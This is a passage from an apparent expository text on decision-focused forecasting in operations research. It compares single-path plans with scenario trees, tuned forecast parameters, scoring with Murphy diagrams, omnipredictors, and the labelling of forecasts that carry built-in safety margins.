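Suppose the hut will burn 10, 20, 30 or 40 bags of logs in the last week, each with probability 1/4. It can buy up to 10 bags in the village at £1 each and more from the valley at £3 each. Each bag it runs short costs £5 in electric heating, and leftover bags are worthless. A village bag is worth buying if the hut has more than a 20 per cent chance of needing it, and a valley bag if the chance is more than 60 per cent. With 5 bags in stock, the hut should buy 10 from the village and 5 from the valley, to have 20. With 30 in stock, it should buy the 10 village bags, to have 40.

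| Forecast of logs needed | Average cost with 5 bags in stock | Average cost with 30 bags in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £62.50 | £12.50 |
| 25 (the mean) | £65.00 | £12.50 |
| 40 | £85.00 | £10.00 |

No single forecast is best in both columns. To choose between 20 and 40, a weather service would need to know the hut's stock as well as its costs and the distribution of demand. Two huts with the same weather and costs might need different forecasts on the same day if their stocks differ.

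The stock can also determine which quantities matter. *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints* (Bruneel, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2026) gives the example of a factory that buys components and sells a finished product, all at uncertain prices. When the factory has no finished goods in stock, the selling price has little effect on its current decision, so the planner should pay more attention to the component prices.

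Rules in the planning software can also change which forecast is best. *Adaptive Decision-Objective Loss for Forecast-then-Optimize in Power Systems* (2023) compared a perfect forecast of electricity demand in Panama with the forecast that led to the lowest total cost. The software had to schedule a fixed share of the forecast load as reserve, even if the forecast was perfect. The perfect forecast led to an average cost of 38,488 dollars. A forecast about 13 per cent away from the real load lowered this to 38,370 dollars, because the operator could use some of the compulsory reserve to cover the difference. This was a two-stage problem, but a planner who applies such a rule every day has the same reason to use a forecast that differs from the outcome.

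### Scaling the path in a simulator

The farm could correct its Monday decision by raising Tuesday's price forecast from 20p to 24p, a factor of 1.2. It would then wait exactly when waiting is worthwhile. In a larger problem nobody knows the right factor in advance, but a planner can look for it by trial. Powell and Ghadimi recommend adding adjustable parameters to the simple single-path plan and tuning them in a simulator that updates the forecasts and replans each period. They argue that industry has long used such parameters informally, as buffer stocks and reserve power, but seldom tunes them systematically.

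The parameters don't have to multiply a forecast. A navigation system could use a chosen percentile of the travel time on each road instead of the mean, which would steer drivers away from roads with occasional very long delays. A trucking company could reduce the cost of each waiting load by an amount that grows with its waiting time, so that no load waits indefinitely. In both cases the planning problem stays as easy to solve as before, and the difficult calculations take place beforehand in the simulator.

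*Stochastic Optimization with Parametric Cost Function Approximations* (2017) applied the method to an energy store with rolling forecasts, and Ghadimi and Powell developed it further. Their system meets demand from a wind farm, a battery and the grid. Each new wind forecast equals the last one plus a random change, so errors accumulate and the forecast for 20 hours ahead is much less reliable than the one for the next hour. The plan limits the wind energy used in each future hour to the forecast multiplied by a factor.

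The algorithm tunes the factors by simulating the cost at two slightly different settings and using the difference in cost to estimate which way to adjust them. Each estimate is noisy, so the algorithm averages it with earlier ones. Like the Nelder–Mead search, it may stop at a local minimum.

The best factor was 1 for every hour only when the forecasts were perfect. At a moderate level of forecast error, a single factor for the whole path improved the result by about 5,000 dollars compared with the unadjusted forecast, while a separate factor for each of 23 hours ahead improved it by at least 40,000 dollars. The right correction evidently depends on how far ahead the forecast is. A real wind farm would probably gain less, because the simulator generated forecast errors in the same way during tuning and testing. The factors also depend only on the distance ahead, so they cannot reproduce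 a forecast that should change with the charge in the battery.

### Fitting a forecast through successive plans

Tuning by trial and error works for 23 factors but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Peršak and Anjos (2024), in *Decision-Focused Forecasting*, train such a network by working out how each forecast affects the whole sequence of decisions that follows.

In the test problem, a battery owner buys and sells electricity at hourly prices that are uncertain when the owner commits to a trade. Each hour, the network forecasts the next 48 prices, a solver finds the best plan for them, and the owner carries out the plan's first hour. The next plan starts from the resulting battery charge. After 48 steps, the training algorithm adds up the actual earnings from the 48 decisions and adjusts the network.

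The adjustment needs the slope of each decision with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$. If $z_t$ is the charge the owner chooses in hour $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast path used to choose it, then

$$\frac{d z_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \hat{y}_t}\,\frac{d \hat{y}_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\frac{d z_{t-1}}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the forecast on this hour's decision. Ordinary decision-focused training includes only this term, because it treats each plan as a separate problem. The second term measures the effect of earlier forecasts through the charge they left in the battery. It penalises a forecast that slightly increases this hour's earnings but leaves the battery empty before an evening of high prices.

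Peršak and Anjos trained the same network in three ways on about five years of hourly data and tested it on the following 14 months, with five training runs for each method. Their method reduced regret by more than 40 per cent on average compared with ordinary decision-focused training, which did slightly better than training for accuracy. With either of the other two methods, replanning every hour was not clearly better than carrying out each 48-hour plan in full, so most of the gain in this problem came from training the forecasts for the way the owner would use them.

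The forecasts did not resemble real prices. They swung up and down much more, in a pattern that changed little over the months but differed between training runs. Peršak and Anjos suggest that training may have settled on one of many local minima.

They call the evidence limited. They used only one problem, with fairly predictable prices, and started every training plan from a half-full battery. The network receives past prices, temperatures and the time, but not the battery's current charge, so its forecasts cannot depend on the stock as the hut's should. The method is also slow, because each pass through the training data requires solving about 2 million planning problems.

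### One path against several scenarios

Scenarios take longer to solve than a single path, so the practical comparison is between a good path and as many scenarios as the planner has time to solve. Wang, Cevik and Bodur (2020), in *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts*, tested this on a factory that makes several products, with set-up costs, overtime, limited storage and a cost for filling orders late. Demand came from real sales data from Walmart and the Ecuadorian grocery chain Corporación Favorita.

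The factory replanned every period, using either a path of mean forecasts or scenarios sampled from the forecast distribution. The forecasts came from a simple model based on the previous period's demand, a moving average, or a neural network called DeepAR. The score was the factory's extra cost compared with that of a factory that knew all future demand.

On the Walmart data, over eight periods and with a single path, the extra cost was 16.8 per cent with the simple model, 10.0 per cent with the moving average and 9.0 per cent with DeepAR. A better forecast of the mean nearly halved the extra cost without changing the planning method. The study chose products for which the forecasting methods differed noticeably, so the typical gain may be smaller.

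Scenarios usually helped as well. On the Favorita data, planning on 15 scenarios cost less than planning on one path for all three forecasting methods. On the Walmart data, a single path from DeepAR sometimes beat nine scenarios from the weaker forecasts. Planning on scenarios from a poor distribution can be worse than ignoring the uncertainty. The scenario tests covered only three products and at most five periods because computing time was limited to three hours.

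The study also tested planning on a deliberately high path, using the top of a 90 per cent prediction interval for every product in every period. This raised the extra cost from 9 to 15 per cent on the Walmart data with DeepAR, and from about 28 to 32 per cent on the Favorita data. With the two simpler models, whose intervals were much wider, the extra cost on the Favorita data exceeded 140 per cent. Two weeks of peak demand for heating pumps seldom occur together, and high demand for every product in every period is similarly very unlikely, so a planner who wants to raise a path needs to choose which parts to raise.

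Göke (2026), in *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage*, found that scenarios had a larger advantage in a harder problem. The model has three zones, loosely based on Switzerland, Germany and France, with wind, solar, gas plants, batteries and pumped-hydro storage. The operator replans every two days, knowing the weather for those two days. Each plan looks up to 16 days ahead, using either one forecast or a scenario tree with 60 nodes. Göke simulated 80 years of weather because shortages depend on rare events.

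With 90 per cent of electricity from wind and solar, planning on one forecast used 7.1 per cent more gas generation than planning with perfect foresight. It also left 0.08 per cent of demand unserved, several times the usual industry standard of 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. The tree left none unserved in any of the cases. The table shows how the extra gas generation changed with forecast quality, measured by the number of days ahead at which forecasts lose almost all their value.

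| Days until forecasts lose almost all value | Extra gas generation, one forecast | Extra gas generation, scenario tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 2.1% |

Looking more than eight days ahead did not help the operator who used one forecast. Beyond that, a fixed value for the energy left in storage was a better guide than the forecast. Longer horizons kept helping the operator who used the tree, though by less and less. This operator emptied storage before a possible surplus, so less wind and solar power went to waste. It also stored energy in the zone that might later run short.

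The benefit depended on how much the system relied on storage. It was marginal with 70 per cent wind and solar. At 85 per cent, planning on one forecast led to 3.1 per cent more gas generation than perfect foresight.

The comparison probably makes the tree look better than it is. Göke created each forecast by adding an error to the actual weather. The single forecast contained one randomly drawn error, while the tree summarised forecasts with many different errors, which partly cancel out. The tree as a whole may therefore have been closer to the truth than any real forecast would be. The single forecast was also a plausible course of events rather than a mean or a path tuned to the cost of decisions, so the study does not show how well the best single path would have performed.

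### The regret of a scenario tree

A planner with time for only a small tree has to decide which histories can share a decision. Bruneel and colleagues prove a formula for the cost of sharing. Write $J$ for the expected cost of the tree's decisions and $v^*$ for the lowest possible expected cost. Then

$$J - v^* = \sum_t \sum_{i} p_{t,i}\,\delta_{t,i},$$

where $p_{t,i}$ is the probability of reaching node $i$ in period $t$, and $\delta_{t,i}$ is the average regret of the decision taken there. Regret here does not involve hindsight. It compares the decision with the best one for someone with the same stock and the same information, assuming that every later decision is the best available. When the regrets are added up over the periods, the expected future costs cancel, leaving only the difference between the two totals. The formula requires that the uncertainty affect costs but not which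 decisions are permitted.

The same sum applies to the farm. When Monday's price is 21p, selling has a regret of 3p a kilowatt-hour, and there is no regret later because the battery is empty. When Monday's price is 19p and the farm commits to selling on Tuesday, Monday's decision has no regret. Tuesday's regret is 8p if the price is 10p and zero if it is 30p, or 4p on average, which replanning recovers.

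An example from Bruneel and colleagues can be read as a trading problem. A trader first pays $x^2/2$ for the right to bet up to $x$ units on a price, with $x$ at most 4, and then bets on a rise or a fall. The price changes by −10, −8, −2 or 4, with equal probability. With full information, the trader buys 4 units and earns 16 on average. Suppose instead that the trader can distinguish only two groups of outcomes. Grouping similar numbers puts −10 with −8 and −2 with 4. The average change in the second group is 1, so the trader bets on a rise and loses money when the price falls by 2, which lowers the average profit to 12. Grouping −10, −8 and −2 together and leaving 4 alone keeps the average profit at 16, because the trader makes the same bet on all three falls. This grouping is nonetheless the worse approximation of the four outcomes by the usual statistical measure of distance.

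Calculating the exact regrets is as hard as solving the original problem, so Bruneel and colleagues train a neural network to estimate them. They build each tree by adding branches where the estimated regret is largest. They tested the method on a battery with simulated prices, the same battery with Belgian prices from 2023 to 2025, and the factory with uncertain component prices. Planning with these trees earned more on average than planning with trees of the same size built by random sampling or by statistical distance. The Belgian test was easier than a test on new prices, because the price model had been fitted to the same three years.

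The trees are still much slower than a single path. In the factory problem, replanning with the largest trees took 6 to 7 seconds, compared with 6 milliseconds for a path of means. The delay hardly matters for a factory that replans every hour, but it would matter to a planner who needs a thousand plans a minute.

### When the forecast keeps changing

A rolling plan changes whenever the forecast does, and changing it can cost money. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, measured this cost with a newsvendor who can order on three dates before the day of sale. Ordering extra units and cancelling them both cost more on each later date.

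The newsvendor can use either of two forecasters who are equally accurate on every date. If average demand will be 20, the stable forecaster might predict an average of 24, then 22, then 21. The unstable one might predict 24, then 18, then 21. A newsvendor who simply followed the unstable forecasts would order 24 units, cancel 6 and then buy 3 back at a higher price.

Over 10,000 simulated periods, a newsvendor who ordered the most profitable quantile on each date earned 0.83 per cent more with the stable forecasts when the profit margin was high and 2.12 per cent more when it was low. When the newsvendor ordered the median on the first two dates and the quantile on the last, the differences were 1.24 and 3.49 per cent. The two forecasters' accuracy scores for each date were practically identical, so these differences could not have been seen from the scores.

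The difference disappeared when the newsvendor waited until the last date to order. But waiting reduced profit by 7 to 8 per cent at the high margin and by 18 to 20 per cent at the low one, because late orders cost more.

The two forecasters' errors followed a fixed pattern, which a newsvendor could have learned and corrected. A forecast that always equals the mean given everything known changes only when news arrives, and the direction of its next change is unpredictable. Holding such a forecast steady means ignoring some of the news. Van Belle and colleagues therefore train their forecasting model for both accuracy and stability, with an adjustable weight on each. The weighting can also apply to only part of the distribution, such as the upper quantiles that determine a shop's orders.

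## Scoring and sharing a forecast made for one decision

The newsvendor with two equally accurate forecasters could tell them apart only by adding up the costs of the orders based on each one's forecasts. Any decision-focused forecast can be scored the same way, on days that were not used to fit it.

The test needs many days because costs vary so much from day to day. Suppose the owner of the station stall compares orders of 140 and 100 sandwiches. Ordering 140 is £16 a day cheaper on average, but it costs £40 more on eight days in ten and saves £240 on the other two. The chance that 100 will look like the better order is 26 per cent after 30 days, 8 per cent after 100 days, and well under 1 per cent after a year.

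The realised cost is also specific to one user. A forecaster who does not know the user's costs can use a score consistent for the statistic, such as the pinball loss for a quantile. For the two shops with a van, the score is the regret, so the forecaster needs the prices, the size of the van and the planning software.

### Rankings that change with the score

A forecast that leads to low-cost decisions can score poorly on the usual measures. Guler and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous one plus random noise, and forecast 400 new values at several quantile levels. The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 4.04 for the 0.8-quantile, 29 per cent worse than the median's 3.12. They then weighted the absolute errors so that forecasting too low counted four times as much as forecasting too high. With this weighting, the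 0.8-quantile scored 1.68, 29 per cent better than the median's 2.36.

In Gneiting's simulation from the opening section, the ranking of three forecasters of a volatile asset depended on the measure used to score them. The table gives all their scores. The last row is for an informed forecaster who learns the measure in advance and reports the statistic that suits it.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error (1 = 100%) | Relative error |
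|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, reports the mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist, always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist, always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Informed, knows the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three forecasters, the informed one has the best score in one column, the optimist in one and the pessimist in two. The forecaster gets the scores in the last row by reporting values that range from almost zero, for percentage error, to about 2.4 times the mean, for relative error, all based on the same distribution. A buyer who picks the measure after the forecasts arrive is mostly testing whether the forecaster guessed which measure it would be.

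### Murphy diagrams

Two forecasters who both aim at the 6/7-quantile can still swap places, because many different losses have that quantile as their best forecast. Each of these losses is a weighted sum of losses on yes-or-no decisions, and users can weight the decisions differently. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, score each yes-or-no decision separately. For a forecast $x$ of the $\tau$-quantile, an outcome $y$ and a threshold $\theta$, the score is

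$$S_\theta(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \tau & \text{if } y \le \theta < x, \\ \tau & \text{if } x \le \theta < y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At the stall, $\theta$ is the number of sandwiches already made, and the decision is whether to make one more. With $\tau = 6/7$, multiplying the score by £7 gives a loss of £1 for a sandwich the owner makes and throws away, and £6 for one a customer wanted but the owner didn't make. A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average score against $\theta$. Ehm and colleagues named it after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who distinguished a forecast's quality from its value, because he published similar diagrams in 1977.

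The stall recorded demand of 60 and 100 on its two ordinary days and 100 and 180 on the two days after a warning. A low forecaster predicts 100 on ordinary days and 160 after a warning, and a high forecaster predicts 110 and 200. The table gives their Murphy diagram as numbers.

| Sandwich | Low forecaster, average daily cost per sandwich | High forecaster, average daily cost per sandwich |
|---|---|---|
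| 61st to 100th | 25p | 25p |
| 101st to 110th | 25p | 75p |
| 111th to 160th | 25p | 25p |
| 161st to 180th | £1.50 | 25p |
| 181st to 200th | 0 | 50p |

Summed over all the sandwiches, the low forecasts cost £55 a day and the high ones £45. But a stall with room for only 160 sandwiches can ignore the last two rows, and the low forecasts then cost it £5 a day less than the high ones. Both stalls lose £6 on a shortage and £1 on a leftover. If one forecaster had the lower cost in some rows and an equal cost in the rest, every owner with that 6-to-1 ratio could safely choose that forecaster. Checking this on past records takes little work, because the curves can jump only at forecast or observed values.

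In theory, a forecaster who knows everything a rival knows, and uses it perfectly, does at least as well as the rival at every threshold. Real forecasters seldom use their information perfectly, and each usually knows something the other does not, so their curves often cross.

For a forecast of the mean, $\theta$ is the price of an investment with an uncertain payoff. The score is proportional to the money the investor loses by buying when the payoff turns out lower than the price, or the profit missed by declining when it turns out higher. Ehm and colleagues show that, with taxes, the investor needs an expectile instead of the mean. Suppose a stake costs £100 and is equally likely to pay £60 or £160. The mean is £110, so an untaxed investor should buy. If the state takes half of any profit and allows no deduction for losses, buying loses £5 on average. The investor should compare the price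 with the 1/3-expectile, which is about £93.

When the forecast is the probability of an event, $\theta$ is the cost ratio, the probability above which a user should act. One diagram therefore covers users with every cost ratio. For a quantile forecast, the cost ratio already determines which quantile to forecast, so an owner with a ratio of 3 to 1 needs a different forecast and diagram from an owner with another ratio.

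Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of US recession probabilities over 186 quarters, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from a model based on interest rates. The professionals had the lower average score at every cost ratio, but the difference was clearly larger than chance only at low ratios, which apply to users for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm. For inflation, the professionals did better than a survey of consumers at low thresholds and worse at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were more accurate during the high inflation that lasted until 1992. These differences were within the range of chance at every threshold. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the method to expected shortfall (also called conditional value-at-risk).

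### Using the number for something else

The stall's order of 140 is a poor forecast of revenue. Selling 140 sandwiches at £7 each would bring in £980 a day, but the stall sells 88 on average and takes £616. Mean demand of 94 would also mislead the accountant, because demand sometimes exceeds the number of sandwiches made. The revenue forecast depends on the order, so someone has to calculate it after the owner has chosen how many to make.

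A forecast made for one decision becomes obsolete when the costs change. If the cost of making a sandwich rose to £2, the fractile would fall from 6/7 to 5/7 and the best order from 140 to 100. Staying at 140 would cost £134 a day instead of £110. The owner would need the distribution to correct the forecast, because the 5/7-quantile can't be worked out from the 6/7-quantile alone.

The opposite error may be worse for other users. Guler and colleagues describe the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who predict more rain than falls, and suggest that the public minds a ruined picnic more than an unexpectedly dry day. For a grower who skips watering because of such a forecast, the dry day is worse.

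### Hedging twice

When a forecast passes through several departments, each may add a safety margin without knowing that another already has. Suppose daily demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a shortage costs £6 a unit and a surplus £1. The margin above the mean that minimises expected cost is about 21 units.

| Departments that add the margin | Order | Average cost per day |
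|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | £56 |
| One | 121 | £32 |
| Two | 143 | £44 |
| Three | 164 | £64 |

Two margins are better than none here, but three are worse. The case in the first row can also arise if each department wrongly assumes that another has already added the margin.

The personal computer maker studied by Guler and colleagues produced demand forecasts close to the 0.8-quantile at every horizon from one to twelve months. A supplier that treated them as expected sales and added its usual buffer would be paying for protection the forecasts already contained. Guler and colleagues also cite studies that found over-optimistic forecasts in supply chains for semiconductors, medical equipment and commercial aircraft, and some of that optimism may be an unlabelled safety margin.

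One department can set the whole margin, or one calculation can set all the margins together, as Dias Garcia and colleagues did when they fitted the load forecast and the reserves to the same cost. Either way, the other departments need to know about the margin.

### One number or the whole distribution

A forecaster who publishes the whole distribution does not need to know anyone's costs. Ehm and colleagues point out that costs are often unknown or confidential, and that a national weather centre serves too many communities to choose one loss function for all of them. Sharing a quantile can also reveal the costs. If a buyer tells a supplier "this is our 6/7-quantile", the supplier can infer that a shortage costs the buyer six times as much as a surplus.

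Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, give the example of a retailer who sells an item for 1 dollar and buys it at a wholesale price that changes daily. At a wholesale price of 20 cents the retailer needs the 0.8-quantile of demand, and at 60 cents the 0.4-quantile. Refitting a model for each day's price would be wasteful. They study omnipredictors, which a forecaster trains once, before knowing the loss. Each user then calculates an action from the forecast and their own loss, without the data. For every loss in a given family, these actions must do about as well as the best rule for that loss in a chosen comparison set.

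Such a forecast need not contain the whole distribution. For a quantity between 0 and 1, a forecaster could divide the range into intervals of width $\varepsilon$ and report $1/\varepsilon$ probabilities, one for each interval. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if the losses are convex and not too steep, roughly $1/\varepsilon^{2/3}$ numbers are enough to choose a nearly optimal action. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is on the order of 100 numbers instead of 1,000. The reduction matters because their algorithm's training time grows exponentially with the number of statistics.

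Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, show that one common method of building these forecasts needs more data than necessary because it first solves a harder problem. Another method needs less data but produces a complicated, randomized forecast. They propose a more direct method without the randomness.

The first argument for a single-number forecast is that it suits the data and software firms have, since the model has fewer quantities to estimate and most machine-learning forecasts are already single numbers. *Forecasting Outside the Box* adds that the heavy computing happens while fitting the model. Each new plan then requires solving only a one-scenario problem, which can still give the best decision if an optimal scenario exists.

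Only the planner whose problem produced the scenario gets that advantage. The best forecast for the two shops without a van was (10, 10), although only ten customers come in total. A colleague who used it to decide how many sales staff to hire would plan for twenty customers. If a firm has enough data to estimate the distribution well, it can avoid this by sharing the distribution and calculating a separate number for each decision.

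### Working out an unstated statistic

People who receive an unlabelled forecast can often work out what it represents from past forecasts and outcomes. If the outcome was at or below the forecast on 80 per cent of days, the forecast behaved like a 0.8-quantile on average. Schmidt and colleagues add a stricter condition. If $X$ is the forecast, $Y$ the outcome and $\mathbf{1}(Y \le X)$ equals 1 when the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise, then a true $\tau$-quantile forecast satisfies

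$$E\,[(\mathbf{1}(Y \le X) - \tau)\, W] = 0$$

for every quantity $W$ that the forecaster knew at the time. In other words, nothing the forecaster knew should help to predict on which days the outcome will exceed the forecast.

The forecast itself is the most useful choice of $W$. Suppose a forecaster reports the 0.2-quantile when demand looks low and the 0.8-quantile when it looks high, and both happen equally often. The outcome is at or below the forecast on half of days, so the forecasts look like medians. Separating the days with low forecasts from those with high ones reveals the two levels. In simulations by Schmidt and colleagues, when $W$ omitted the forecast, the test could no longer detect forecasts whose level shifted in a way other than the assumed one.

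They applied the method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of the next quarter's economic growth from 1969 to 2012. The forecasts made at the end of each quarter were consistent with a constant quantile level of 0.59 (standard error 0.04), so a median forecast would have been lower. For mid-quarter forecasts, a level that rose with predicted growth fitted better. Their estimates imply a level of about 0.46 when the Fed predicted no growth and 0.63 when it predicted 4 per cent. At low or negative growth, they could not rule out a median forecast except in extreme cases.

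Guler and colleagues, using data from 1969 to 2000, had found that the Fed's growth forecasts were closer to the 0.4-quantile, on the other side of the median. They looked for the level at which a quantile regression of outcomes on forecasts has intercept 0 and slope 1, and could not reject any of the levels they tried from 0.30 to 0.45. Differences in the years covered, the timing of the forecasts within the quarter and the methods may all contribute to the disagreement. With one forecast a quarter, it is hard to tell a deliberate tilt from a run of chance errors.

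The rainfall evidence is stronger. Schmidt and colleagues used 2,192 daily forecasts for London from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and treated them as expectiles, because rainfall is exactly zero on many days. They firmly rejected a constant expectile level. Their estimates imply a level of about 0.46 for a forecast of 2 millimetres and 0.70 for one of 10 millimetres.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest several reasons for these patterns. The public pays most attention to forecasts of extreme events, so the experts who tune a weather model may have an incentive to overstate them. Some geoscientists also want forecasts to vary as much as real rainfall does, which is impossible for a forecast at a constant level. The Fed may overreact to news or underestimate how far its own policies will bring growth back to normal. Whatever the reason, they advise London's weather presenters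 not to exaggerate heavy-rain forecasts any further, because doing so would be another case of hedging twice.

A reader can at best infer from past forecasts which statistic was reported, not the loss function behind it. Even the statistic can be ambiguous. If the distribution is always normal, for example, the 0.40-quantile and the 0.35-expectile are nearly the same number.

### What a label should contain

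The stall could label its forecast "140 sandwiches: the 6/7-quantile of tomorrow's demand, chosen because each sandwich short costs £6 and each one left over costs £1, safety margin included". The accountant can then see that 140 is not expected sales, the kitchen knows not to add a margin, and the owner knows when a price change means the forecast needs recalculating.

Anyone with the records can check the first half of the label, that demand should be at or below the number on at least 6/7 of days. Passing this check does not make a forecast good, since reporting the same number every day can also pass it. Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting the 0.9-quantile of wind speed two hours ahead. The actual speed was below the forecast 89.7 per cent of the time with the first method and 90.9 per cent with the second. But the first method's forecasts averaged 9.2 metres a second,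 against 9.7 for the second, so it gave a tighter limit with nearly the same reliability. The first method also did better in the Murphy diagram.

Sometimes the forecaster cannot describe the forecast as a familiar statistic, as with a driving time fitted only to the courier's choice of route. The label should then give the decision, the costs, the available corrections and the planning software, and warn that the number is not an estimate of the driving time.
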